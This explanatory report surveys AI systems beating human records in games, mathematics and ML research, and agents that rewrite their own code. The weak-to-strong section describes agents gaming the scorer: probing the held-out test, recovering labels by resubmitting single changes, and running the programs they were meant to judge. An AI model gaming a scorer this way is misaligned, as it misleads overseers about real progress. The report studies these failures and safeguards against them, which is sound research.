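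Replays of live games exposed another fault. On one turn, the player sold its entire team far more often than it did in simulation, because the simulator and the live connection encoded a single input differently. Simulated games alone could not have revealed this mismatch.

Simulated results can also match real ones by accident. At one stage, the exam results matched the live results only because two errors cancelled out. The late-game opponents were too strong, and the simulator overstated how fast TavernAgent's own team grew.

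### Has TavernAgent surpassed the best humans?

TavernAgent's rating rose from 6,000 to 14,007 over 392 logged games, then to about 15,000 by the end of the study. Ma and Wang argue that this rating understates its strength, because a rating takes many games to build up and the agent had played for only two weeks. They therefore compared its latest results with those of the server's ten highest-rated players, using a public website that tracks rating changes.

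| Results | Average placement | First place | Top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| TavernAgent, last 20 tracker records | 1.60 | 80% | 90% |
| Ten highest-rated players, last 20 records each | 2.34 | 59% | 81% |
| TavernAgent versions 19–23, 46 logged games without technical failures | 2.37 | 32.6% | 91.3% |
| TavernAgent versions 19–23, all 56 logged games | 2.54 | 30.4% | 87.5% |

The top row is evidence that TavernAgent is better than the best humans, but 20 records is a small sample. If each record were one game, the 95% interval for its first-place rate would run from about 58% to 92%, which just includes the top ten's 59%.

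The larger problem is the gap between the tracker's 80% and the 33% in the agent's own logs. The tracker estimates placements from rating changes, and one record can cover several games. TavernAgent gained about 64 rating points per record, but only about 23 per game while versions 19 to 23 were climbing in the logged games. This suggests that some records combined two or three games. If the tracker treated several moderate gains as one excellent result, it would overstate the results of a player whose rating was climbing. The top ten would not have benefited in the same way, since their ratings barely changed. Ma and Wang call the comparison fair because the tracker uses the same method for every player, but that doesn't remove this possible bias.

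The agent's position on the ladder also gives little support to the stronger claim. One opponent was rated 17,583, well above the agent's 15,000, and the median rating among the 29 opponents that Ma and Wang could look up was 13,294. They conclude, more cautiously than the comparison suggests, that TavernAgent plays "at the level of the server's best players". A few hundred more games played by one frozen version, with exact placements recorded, would settle the question.

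People also helped, though much less than in earlier game projects. One person sent 418 messages, 0.6% of all the messages in the project. Most were requests for progress reports or dealt with routine matters, but about 100 set or changed a goal, 33 approved a proposal, 25 corrected an agent and 21 settled a question about the rules. In live games, a person pressed the keys that the AI named but made no decisions, so the AI had no advantage from pressing keys faster than a human could.

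AutoTavern's result in a big-budget commercial game therefore comes close to resolving the 2023 forecast as "yes". It also answers one objection to the Dota 2 result, that people had to do the engineering.

### Building a player and being one

The models behind AutoTavern are much worse at Hearthstone Battlegrounds than TavernAgent, the player they built. Ma and Wang tested this with TavernBench, a set of 960 decisions from the game, and every system answered the same 368 of them. A typical question is which arrangement of minions wins most often, or whether to buy a minion or upgrade the tavern. On the questions about play, TavernAgent scored 91%, GPT-6 Astra, the best language model, scored 63%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52%.

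GPT-6 Astra answered 95% of questions correctly when they asked only what a card or rule would do, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Choosing a good move is harder because it requires predicting the outcome of a fight that involves chance.

On most of the play questions, however, TavernAgent could use TavernGym to simulate each option 256 times, while the language models had only text. When Ma and Wang gave five models access to the same simulator, GPT-6 Astra's score on 144 short-term decisions rose from 62% to 97%, close to TavernAgent's 99%. The simulator therefore accounts for most of the difference on these questions. The language models also used little or no reasoning, to keep them fast, so they could have scored higher.

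Questions about longer-term plans are a better test of judgement, because TavernAgent answered them without running simulations. It scored 75%, compared with 54% for GPT-6 Astra and an expected 25% from guessing. The comparison still favours TavernAgent somewhat, because the correct answers were found by having an earlier version of TavernAgent play out each plan 128 times. The best plan was therefore the one that worked best for a player that plays like that version.

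Speed is a separate obstacle. A late turn lasts about two minutes and can involve a hundred operations, which leaves roughly a second for each. TavernAgent needs 0.03 seconds per decision. Most of the language models need between 1.4 and 26 seconds, and the only one estimated to answer within a second scored 26%. A slow but capable model can still do well by building a fast player beforehand, as in AutoTavern.

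### Speedruns

Speedrunners try to finish video games as fast as possible, and they keep detailed records. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with the human records in nine games. No agent matched a record under the standard budget, and the best agent took more than twice as long as the record on average.

Longer games were especially hard. In live play, Claude Opus 5 needed 160,021 frames to win the first badge in Pokémon, about four times the human record of roughly 40,435. GPT-5.6 Sol needed 283,474, and most of the other models never won the badge.

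In a second setting, the agents edited a complete list of button presses, replayed it and tried to improve the time over 200 turns. This is a self-improvement loop that changes the solution but not the model. On the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced very different results depending on how the loop began and how often it could test its ideas:

- Starting from nothing, it finished in 1,918 frames.
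- Starting from a slow run of 9,498 frames, it improved only to 9,428.
- Starting from the same slow run, but with up to 200 trial runs per turn, it reached 1,847, within 7% of the human record.

The agent could not get past a poor starting point until it could test many alternatives. With the same allowance, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record on a Super Mario Land level after about 220,000 test runs over 114 hours.

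Even those close results are less impressive than they sound, because the human records come from people playing in real time, while the agents could adjust every frame and try again. A fairer comparison would be with tool-assisted speedruns, which people construct frame by frame. Fujinuma and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 2003 run of this kind for Super Mario Bros. The model shortened it by three frames out of 18,834, about a twentieth of a second, but people had already replaced the 2003 run with faster ones.

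### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and its sister company Kaggle, has language models play each other without tools. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models available in February 2026. In chess, a model reads the position and the earlier moves as text, then has four attempts to give a legal move. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest chess rating, 1325, but the scale sets the weakest model at zero, so it can't be compared with a human rating.

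Skill in one game did not carry over reliably to another. Gemini 3 Pro also led in Werewolf, a game of persuasion in which players hide their roles, but it lost money at poker. GPT-5.2 won at poker by a clear margin, over 180,000 hands, but came fourth in chess. Weaker models also had trouble with the rules of chess. Some needed more than five retries per game, mostly in the second half, when memorised openings no longer helped.

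Older results allow a rough comparison with human players. The chess news site Chessdom reported in August 2025 that o3, an OpenAI model, had an estimated human rating of 1686, which is ordinary club strength. Gemini 3 Pro later finished 316 points above o3 in Game Arena. If that gap carried over to the human scale, Gemini would be rated near 2000, which is strong club level but well short of the 2500 required of a grandmaster. Results were weaker in *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), where none of the 13 language models tested beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

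In *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, Google acknowledged that specialised programs would beat every frontier model "without a doubt". The platform has since grown to ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines them into one ranking, with equal weight for each game. Two of the games, checkers and Four in a Row, are solved, so an agent could match the best existing play but never surpass it. The ranking is useful for comparing models, but a new leader is not necessarily any closer to the best human.

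Frontier models are quickly getting better at directly playing at least one game, the single-player card game Slay the Spire. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that they now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas only months earlier they could barely win at all.

### One hour to build a StarCraft player

A language model that can build a game player may still build a weak one. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave nine language models one hour each to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game from 1998. The models could run practice games, read the logs and revise their code. GPT-6 Astra wrote the best programs, but they won only 7% of games against the three strongest programs written by people.

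The best predictor of a model's score was how often it practised against strong opponents. GPT-6 Astra began doing so early in the hour, while its program was still losing to them. A beginner in self-play learns very little from constant defeats, but a language model can read the log of a lost game, look for what went wrong and change that part of the code. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring mid-table despite practising almost entirely against weaker programs.

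The one-hour limit makes this a much harder test than AutoTavern, where agents took four days to release a first version and a person set their goals. McPheeters did not test whether more time would close the gap.

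## Mathematics, algorithms and machine learning: search against an automatic scorer

The language models that wrote StarCraft programs had to run whole matches to test whether a change helped. Many problems in mathematics and computing have a more direct scorer, such as a program that counts the multiplications in an algorithm, times a piece of code or checks a proof. Language models have broken human records by searching for solutions that do well on scorers like these, and in autumn 2026 they settled several famous open problems. Most of these searches improved the answer to one problem without changing the model that found it.

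### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve is Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Both systems keep a pool of programs and use a language model to propose changes to them. FunSearch rewrote a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of attempts from small models. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, rewrites whole files and needs only thousands of attempts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop with five steps.

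1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies a scorer that turns each solution into one or more numbers.
2. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from the pool and puts it in a prompt, along with other good programs and their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit, in the form of lines to find and lines to put in their place.
4. The scorer runs the edited program, starting with cheap tests so that bad edits fail early.
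5. The program joins the pool with its score. Later rounds build on the better programs, but the pool also keeps some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on one idea.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection, with the language model as the source of variation and the scorer as the test of fitness.

The evolved program often searches for the answer rather than being the answer itself. On many mathematical problems, each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best solution found so far. Early programs made large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

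Novikov and colleagues also tested whether building on earlier attempts helps, which is necessary to support a claim of self-improvement. For comparison, they gave the language model the same starting program every time, so that no attempt could build on an earlier one. The full loop did clearly better on both problems they tested, with the same computing budget. In Lu's small experiment with hidden rules, by contrast, a fresh search was nearly as good as a self-revising one.

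Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

People chose and framed these problems. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested most of those on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to present them to the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

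### Multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices $A$ and $B$ takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the product $C$. The top-right entry, for example, is $c_{12} = a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of Strassen's seven products are

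$$\rho_1 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad \rho_2 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

Their sum is $c_{12}$, because the two $a_{11}b_{22}$ terms cancel. That alone saves no multiplications, but $\rho_1$ is also used to compute $c_{22}$, and $\rho_2$ to compute $c_{11}$. Sharing products between entries this way removes one multiplication overall.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. Using Strassen's method on the blocks, and again inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

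Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* gives the general form of such a method:

$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Here $L_s(A)$ and $R_s(B)$ are weighted sums of the entries of $A$ and $B$, respectively. The method multiplies the two sums, and the matrix $P_s$ sets how much of the result goes into each entry of the answer. The number of multiplications is $r$. For 4×4 matrices and $r = 48$, the search has to find 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations exactly.

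AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these weights rather than guessing them directly. It started from a standard program that adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error. The scorer ran each version from several random starts and recorded the smallest $r$ it reached and how often. It also rounded every weight to a whole or half number before checking, so a method that was only approximately right could not pass. The successful program took 15 successive edits, which, among other changes, added random noise to the search and a penalty that pulled the weights towards whole and half numbers.

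AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, which can include the square root of −1. It also improved the best known count for 13 other matrix shapes.

The record holds among methods that can be nested to multiply larger matrices, a qualification that *AlphaEvolve* gives only in a footnote. *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that a trick Winograd published in 1968 already multiplied 4×4 matrices of numbers with 48 multiplications. Winograd's trick can't be nested, because it relies on $ab = ba$, which is true of numbers but not of the matrix blocks that nesting puts in their place. AlphaEvolve's method can be nested, as Strassen's can. For a 4,096×4,096 matrix, six levels of nesting would save about 12% of the multiplications that Strassen's method needs.

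Mathematicians have since improved the method. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic used a symmetry of the problem to convert the weights to ordinary fractions, so the method no longer needs complex numbers. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar result. Their *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) then reduced the method's rounding errors. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) cut the additions and other simple operations to 204, but does not claim that the method runs faster on real hardware. Nobody has found a method with 47 multiplications that works for ordinary numbers, and Epoch AI lists finding one as an open problem.

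For very large matrices, people already had methods that were far better in theory than AlphaEvolve's. The number of operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^\omega$, where $\omega$ is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Nesting AlphaEvolve's method gives an exponent of about 2.79, slightly below Strassen's 2.81. Decades of human work had already lowered the upper limit on $\omega$ to about 2.371 by 2024 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

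An unreleased OpenAI model then surpassed that work too, proving in October 2026 that $\omega$ is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Human researchers have since reproduced that result. In November OpenAI announced a proof that $\omega$ is exactly 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2. Maier knew of no outside assessment of that proof by the end of the month.

The October proof shows that fast methods exist but does not produce one. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), it gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) later gave an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. Neither result settles the 4×4 case. The November manuscript's lower limit for that size is 12 multiplications, far too low to rule out a method with 47.

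### Three contests with human researchers

In three other projects, agents ran most of the search themselves and beat a human baseline.

| | Packing 27 circles | Training a small language model | Training a strong model with a weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 2.685350 | 2,990 steps | 0.23 |
| Best agent result | 2.685979 | 2,930 steps | 0.97 |
| Margin | 0.023% | 2% | 0.74 on a scale where 1 is full success |
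| Agents' budget | about $14 for the winning loop | about 14,000 GPU-hours | 800 agent-hours, about $18,000 |
| Did the gain hold elsewhere? | not on large packings, until a second run of the loop | doubtful for larger models | yes on two new datasets for the best method; no clear gain from another at production scale |

**Circle packing.** The task is to fit a given number of circles into a square without overlaps so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The website Packomania has tracked the best known arrangements for decades. Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026) reports that an agent built on Claude beat the record for 27 circles, which D. W. Cantrell had set in 2011.

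The agent received a benchmark but no algorithm. In each round it changed its solver, tested it and recorded the result. The solver it wrote searches only over the positions of the circles' centres. Once the centres are in place, standard software can find the best radii $r_i$ exactly, by solving

$$\max \sum_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i + r_j \le d_{ij}, \quad 0 \le r_i \le e_i$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between centres $i$ and $j$, and $e_i$ is the distance from centre $i$ to the nearest edge. This formulation was already in the literature, and Cognizant acknowledges that none of the solver's techniques is new.

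Cognizant then ran every version of the solver 50 times from different random starts. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, reached the record in 5 of its 50 runs (10%). After about $12 of further self-improvement, the solver reached it in 7 of 50 (14%). Cognizant concludes that the loop made the solver more reliable, but luck could easily produce a difference that small. The record is real, but the loop contributed almost nothing to it because the first version could already reach it.

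The record's age also makes it look harder to beat than it was. Cognizant describes it as unchallenged since 2011, so few people may have tried to beat it. The agent only matched the best known value for 26 circles, a case that AlphaEvolve and other AI systems had worked on.

The first solver did worse than the records on large packings. A few days later, Cognizant ran the loop again and got a solver better suited to them. With more computing time, the new solver beat the published record for 21 of the 92 sizes from 2 to 93 circles, tied 45 and fell short on 26. Most of those 21 records were recent, and Cognizant expects some of its own to fall soon.

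**The NanoGPT speedrun.** Researchers often use the term autoresearch for an agent running the improvement loop on a model's training code. A popular setting is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible. On one track, competitors can change only the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights), the initial weights and some related settings. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach that level.

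Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents, one running GPT-5.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.7, worked on this track for two weeks. Both beat the human baseline, and Opus 4.7 took the record. Removing 60 steps took a great deal of computing, about 10,000 training runs across the two agents. A search that large can also produce a winning result by chance, as AutoTavern's did.

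The bigger doubt is whether the improvement matters outside the competition. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger follow-up, in which 18 models completed 153 runs of up to eight days each on eight GPUs. The company is not confident that methods found in a speedrun would work at larger scale or be useful in real model training. An optimizer tuned to save steps on one small model may depend on peculiarities of that model.

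**Weak-to-strong training.** Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem from AI safety research: how to train a strong model when a weaker model supplies all the labels. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered, or

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

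Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% then has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 shared code and findings and reached 0.97 in five days. The human baseline was modest, though, because the researchers did not invent new methods and, at eight hours a day, would have worked about 110 hours in total, compared with the agents' 800.

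The agents could also submit predictions to the scorer as often as they liked, which human researchers would not normally allow themselves to do. This let them use the held-out test to guide their predictions. Some agents trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Others recovered correct labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On coding problems, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. None of the researchers had predicted these forms of reward hacking.

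The tests on new data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The agents had developed their methods on people's preferences between chatbot answers. Wen and colleagues applied two of these methods to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best method worked on both, but the second worked only on mathematics. They also applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise.

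Human guidance helped at the start. When the researchers gave each agent a different broad direction to explore, the group improved faster and ended with a higher score than nine agents without directions, which soon converged on a few similar ideas. But prescribing a fixed workflow made the agents perform worse.

### How a proof checker works as a scorer

A computer can check a proof even though there is no quantity to optimise, such as a running time or a sum of radii. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write a theorem and its proof as code. A small core program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the theorem's assumptions or results that Lean has already checked. It either accepts the proof or reports an error.

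This makes Lean an unusually good scorer. An agent can try thousands of faulty arguments and lose only computing time, because Lean will reject them all. A proof that Lean has checked also needs no held-out test, since new data cannot make the theorem false. However, an incomplete proof gets no partial score. Agents can get around this by splitting a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, that Lean checks separately. The error messages then show which part still needs work.

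Reward hacking is still possible if the formal statement differs from the one people care about. An agent could prove an easier theorem with the same name, or add an axiom that assumes the answer. OpenAI's November proof about matrix multiplication shows how to guard against this. As Maier explains, a short file defines what counts as an algorithm, how to count its operations and what $\omega$ means. A tool called Comparator can check that the proof establishes exactly that statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. People then only have to read the short file instead of the 111-page argument.

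The formal statement needs careful reading because it is slightly narrower than the manuscript's. It covers algorithms that add, subtract and multiply, while the manuscript also allows division. Lean's check also doesn't cover the manuscript's exact limit for each matrix size, so the figure of 12 for 4×4 matrices depends on the written argument.

The proof belongs to a collection of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI publishes as "raw research data". In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of the collection's algebraic geometry manuscripts because of a sign error. None of the three was in Lean, so no proof checker had verified them, which shows the value of having one. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), puts the collection at 730 manuscripts in 375 series, with about 42% of the main results formalised. The model received about 4,000 research questions, and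 each published result took about three hours of its thinking on average. If each series came from one question, roughly one question in eleven led to a published result.

### Three proofs from autumn 2026

Three other AI results from that autumn answered questions that had defeated human experts. People guided them to very different degrees.

The **Exponential Time Hypothesis** was the conjecture that the running time of any algorithm for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. 3-SAT is a puzzle in which each clue mentions three true-or-false variables and the aim is to satisfy every clue. Trying all the combinations takes $2^n$ attempts. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it with an algorithm that takes only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where $o(n)$ grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI's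 refutation came with a Lean proof. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of the company's algorithm without human input. The result does not settle whether P equals NP, because $2^{o(n)}$ can still grow much faster than any fixed power of $n$.

The **Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture** limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. It implies that for yes-or-no questions, an ordinary computer can match a quantum one on most random inputs without reading exponentially more of the data. Physical Superintelligence, a startup that built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the conjecture in early November. The Quantum Insider reported that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean has checked the proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two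 namesakes, wrote that human experts had also worked through and understood it.

The proof of the **Riemann hypothesis**, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, had the most human guidance. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, steered the approach and worked with Claude on the proof, which Anthropic released on 20 November. Alpöge, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. The Lean community certified it the next day, and a 76,000-line version followed within the week.

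### Better answers and better agents

The three proofs are the clearest cases so far of AI surpassing the human state of the art in science, because nobody had solved these problems before. They are weak evidence for self-improvement, since they show what a strong model can do with enough computing time and a reliable checker, but not that its earlier attempts made it better at mathematics.

AlphaEvolve's work on matrices is better evidence that building on earlier attempts helps, because the version that could not do so did worse. But AlphaEvolve improved a program for one kind of problem, not the language models that wrote it. The weak-to-strong agents also accumulated useful findings over five days, and comparing them with agents that started afresh each day would show how much those findings helped. The circle-packing record does not show that building on earlier attempts helped, because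 the first version of the solver was already good enough to set it.

Two of these systems could also change a small part of how they worked. AlphaEvolve can evolve the instructions in its own prompts, and its results on matrix multiplication got worse when Novikov and colleagues turned this feature off. Cognizant ran six versions of its loop, and the one allowed to rewrite its own improvement process set the record. Each version ran only once, so this may be a coincidence. AIDE² and other agents that edit their own code go much further.

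### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

In one case, Google used the search system AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of its Gemini models, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on.

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big matrices. An AI chip does this by cutting them into smaller tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. Engineers used to spend months writing rules for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve evolved a new rule in days, scoring candidates by their measured running time on real chips. Changing the tile size does not change what the program computes, so AlphaEvolve could not gain speed by producing wrong answers.

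Novikov and colleagues used half of the matrix shapes to guide the search and kept the other half for testing. The new rule made this part of the software 23% faster on average than the expert-designed rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A separate AlphaEvolve rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. That gain held on unseen workloads and after Google deployed the rule across its data centres.

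This creates a feedback loop, because a Gemini model helped make later Gemini models faster to train, but the loop is weak and slow. The two percentages imply that the software took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. Ten successive cuts of 1% would shorten training by about 10%, and Novikov and colleagues say that each round of feedback takes months.

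Cheaper training also doesn't by itself make the next model better at finding improvements, which recursive self-improvement requires. A more direct route would be to train the next model on AlphaEvolve's discoveries, which Novikov and colleagues call a natural next step. That model might then do better on other problems as well.

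## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve made Gemini's training more efficient but did not change most of its own search process. An agent can also modify itself directly by rewriting its harness, which is ordinary code that a language model can edit. Agents that do this have improved a great deal, and one now matches or beats an agent that engineers developed over two years. Some evidence suggests that these agents also get better at improving themselves, but there is no evidence that their improvement speeds up.

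### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with some way of acting, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility it should maximise. The usual choice of utility is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

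$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, $t$ is the current step and $T$ is the last one. The proof searcher generates candidate programs together with proofs about them. The machine switches to a new program only when it has a proof that switching now gives higher utility than keeping the current code.

The proof has to show that rewriting the code now is better than leaving it as it is and continuing to search for another rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources, and that the machine can't get stuck on a small gain that blocks a larger one.

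But the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Some useful rewrites have no proof, because any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, almost no change to a modern agent can be proved useful. For example, nobody can prove that a coding agent will do better with a tool for running tests, because that depends on how a particular language model reacts to the tool.

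### Testing instead of proof

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a command line and a file editor. The model's weights stay frozen. The system runs for 80 rounds of four steps each.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that scored well and have few offspring, but it can pick any of them.
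2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding problems, proposes one new feature, and edits its own code to add it.
3. The edited agent attempts ten coding problems, and more if it does well.
4. The edited agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The last step lets the search build good versions from bad ones. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working agent, one bad edit made later progress harder, and the final result was worse.

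They also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit. That version improved at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence that the rewritten agents were better at editing agents than the original was, which is the basic requirement for recursive self-improvement.

On SWE-bench, a set of problems from real Python projects, the agents' success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents had learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make smaller edits, and to try several solutions and have a model choose among them. These changes also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the rewritten harness raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

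Selection inflated some of the scores. The best agent reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems that guided the search, but 30.7% on the full benchmark. It did not surpass the best human-designed agents. After a run of about two weeks, it roughly matched the best open-source agent whose SWE-bench results had been checked, but scored below the best closed-source ones.

Unlike a correct proof, a test can let useless changes through. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in general, no automatic check that always finishes can both reject every useless rewrite and accept every useful one. A check can do both if the number of candidates and the length of each test are limited, but passing it then shows only that a rewrite does better on those tests.

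### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better also edits itself better. Improving at an unrelated skill, such as writing poetry, would not make it better at editing itself. People wrote the step that turns test results into instructions for the next edit, and the system could not change that step.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing both the part that does the task and the part that proposes edits, and it can rewrite either. On Polyglot it improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers, reaching 71% accuracy compared with 63% for a human-built reviewer. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to this task by hand reached 59%, but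 the difference between it and the hyperagent was not statistically significant.

A second experiment tested whether the editing procedure itself had improved. Its measure is

$$\text{imp@}k = \text{score of the best of } k \text{ new agents} - \text{score of the starting agent}$$

The researchers took hyperagents that had practised on paper reviewing and robot training and gave them the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze the editing procedure and used it to produce 50 new agents.

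| Carried over to the new task | imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The part that does tasks | 0.10 |
| The part that proposes edits | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the editing procedure, so practice on one kind of task had made the procedure better at improving agents for another. It had gained a record of which changes helped and a memory of lessons for later rounds. According to one entry, a correction to an overly harsh paper reviewer had gone too far, and the next version accepted 94% of papers.

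The table probably exaggerates the advantage, because the starting agent scored zero partly by answering in the wrong format. Fixing the format alone would account for much of the measured gain. Earlier practice helped at first, but the advantage shrank when the hyperagents could keep rewriting their editing procedures. After 200 rounds, those with earlier practice scored 0.64 and those without it scored 0.61, which is not a significant difference.

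People still chose the tasks, the tests and the rule for picking parents. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

### AIDE²

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied self-rewriting to an agent for machine-learning research. Their company, Weco AI, sells such an agent, so they could compare the result with one that the company's engineers had been improving for two years.

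The system, called AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model. In the outer loop, another agent improves the research agent. One round of the outer loop works like this:

1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best version so far.
2. The rewritten agent, $a$, works on each of $T$ tasks. It edits the task's code again and again, guided by a public score, until it has spent a fixed budget in dollars.
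3. The agent hands in one solution for each task.
4. The system scores each solution on private data that the agent never sees. It averages these private scores, $s_1$ to $s_T$, into a grade, $g(a)$.
5. If the grade is higher than the previous best, the rewritten agent becomes the new starting point.

The grade is therefore

$$g(a) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T}{T}$$

The tasks cover machine learning, algorithms for puzzles like those in programming contests, and harnesses for other agents. This variety favours changes that help across tasks over tricks for a single task.

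The fixed budget covers the cost of both using the language model and running the code. It prevents the outer loop from raising the grade by producing agents that spend more, so a higher grade means that the agent does more with the same budget.

Keeping the public and private scores apart guards against a different shortcut. An agent that tries hundreds of solutions against one score will find some that suit that particular data by luck or exploit a flaw in it. If the same score also decided which agents survived, the loop would favour agents that were good at finding such solutions. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best agent on the public score but lost to it on the private one, so the public score alone would have let them through.

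The main run lasted eight days. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own agent scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites, so the number accepted varies a lot from run to run.

The outer agent could see the private grades, and 99 attempts are enough to overfit to them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the run. In the table, version 47 is the best agent from the first half of the run, and version 85 is the final one. The ± figures are standard errors.

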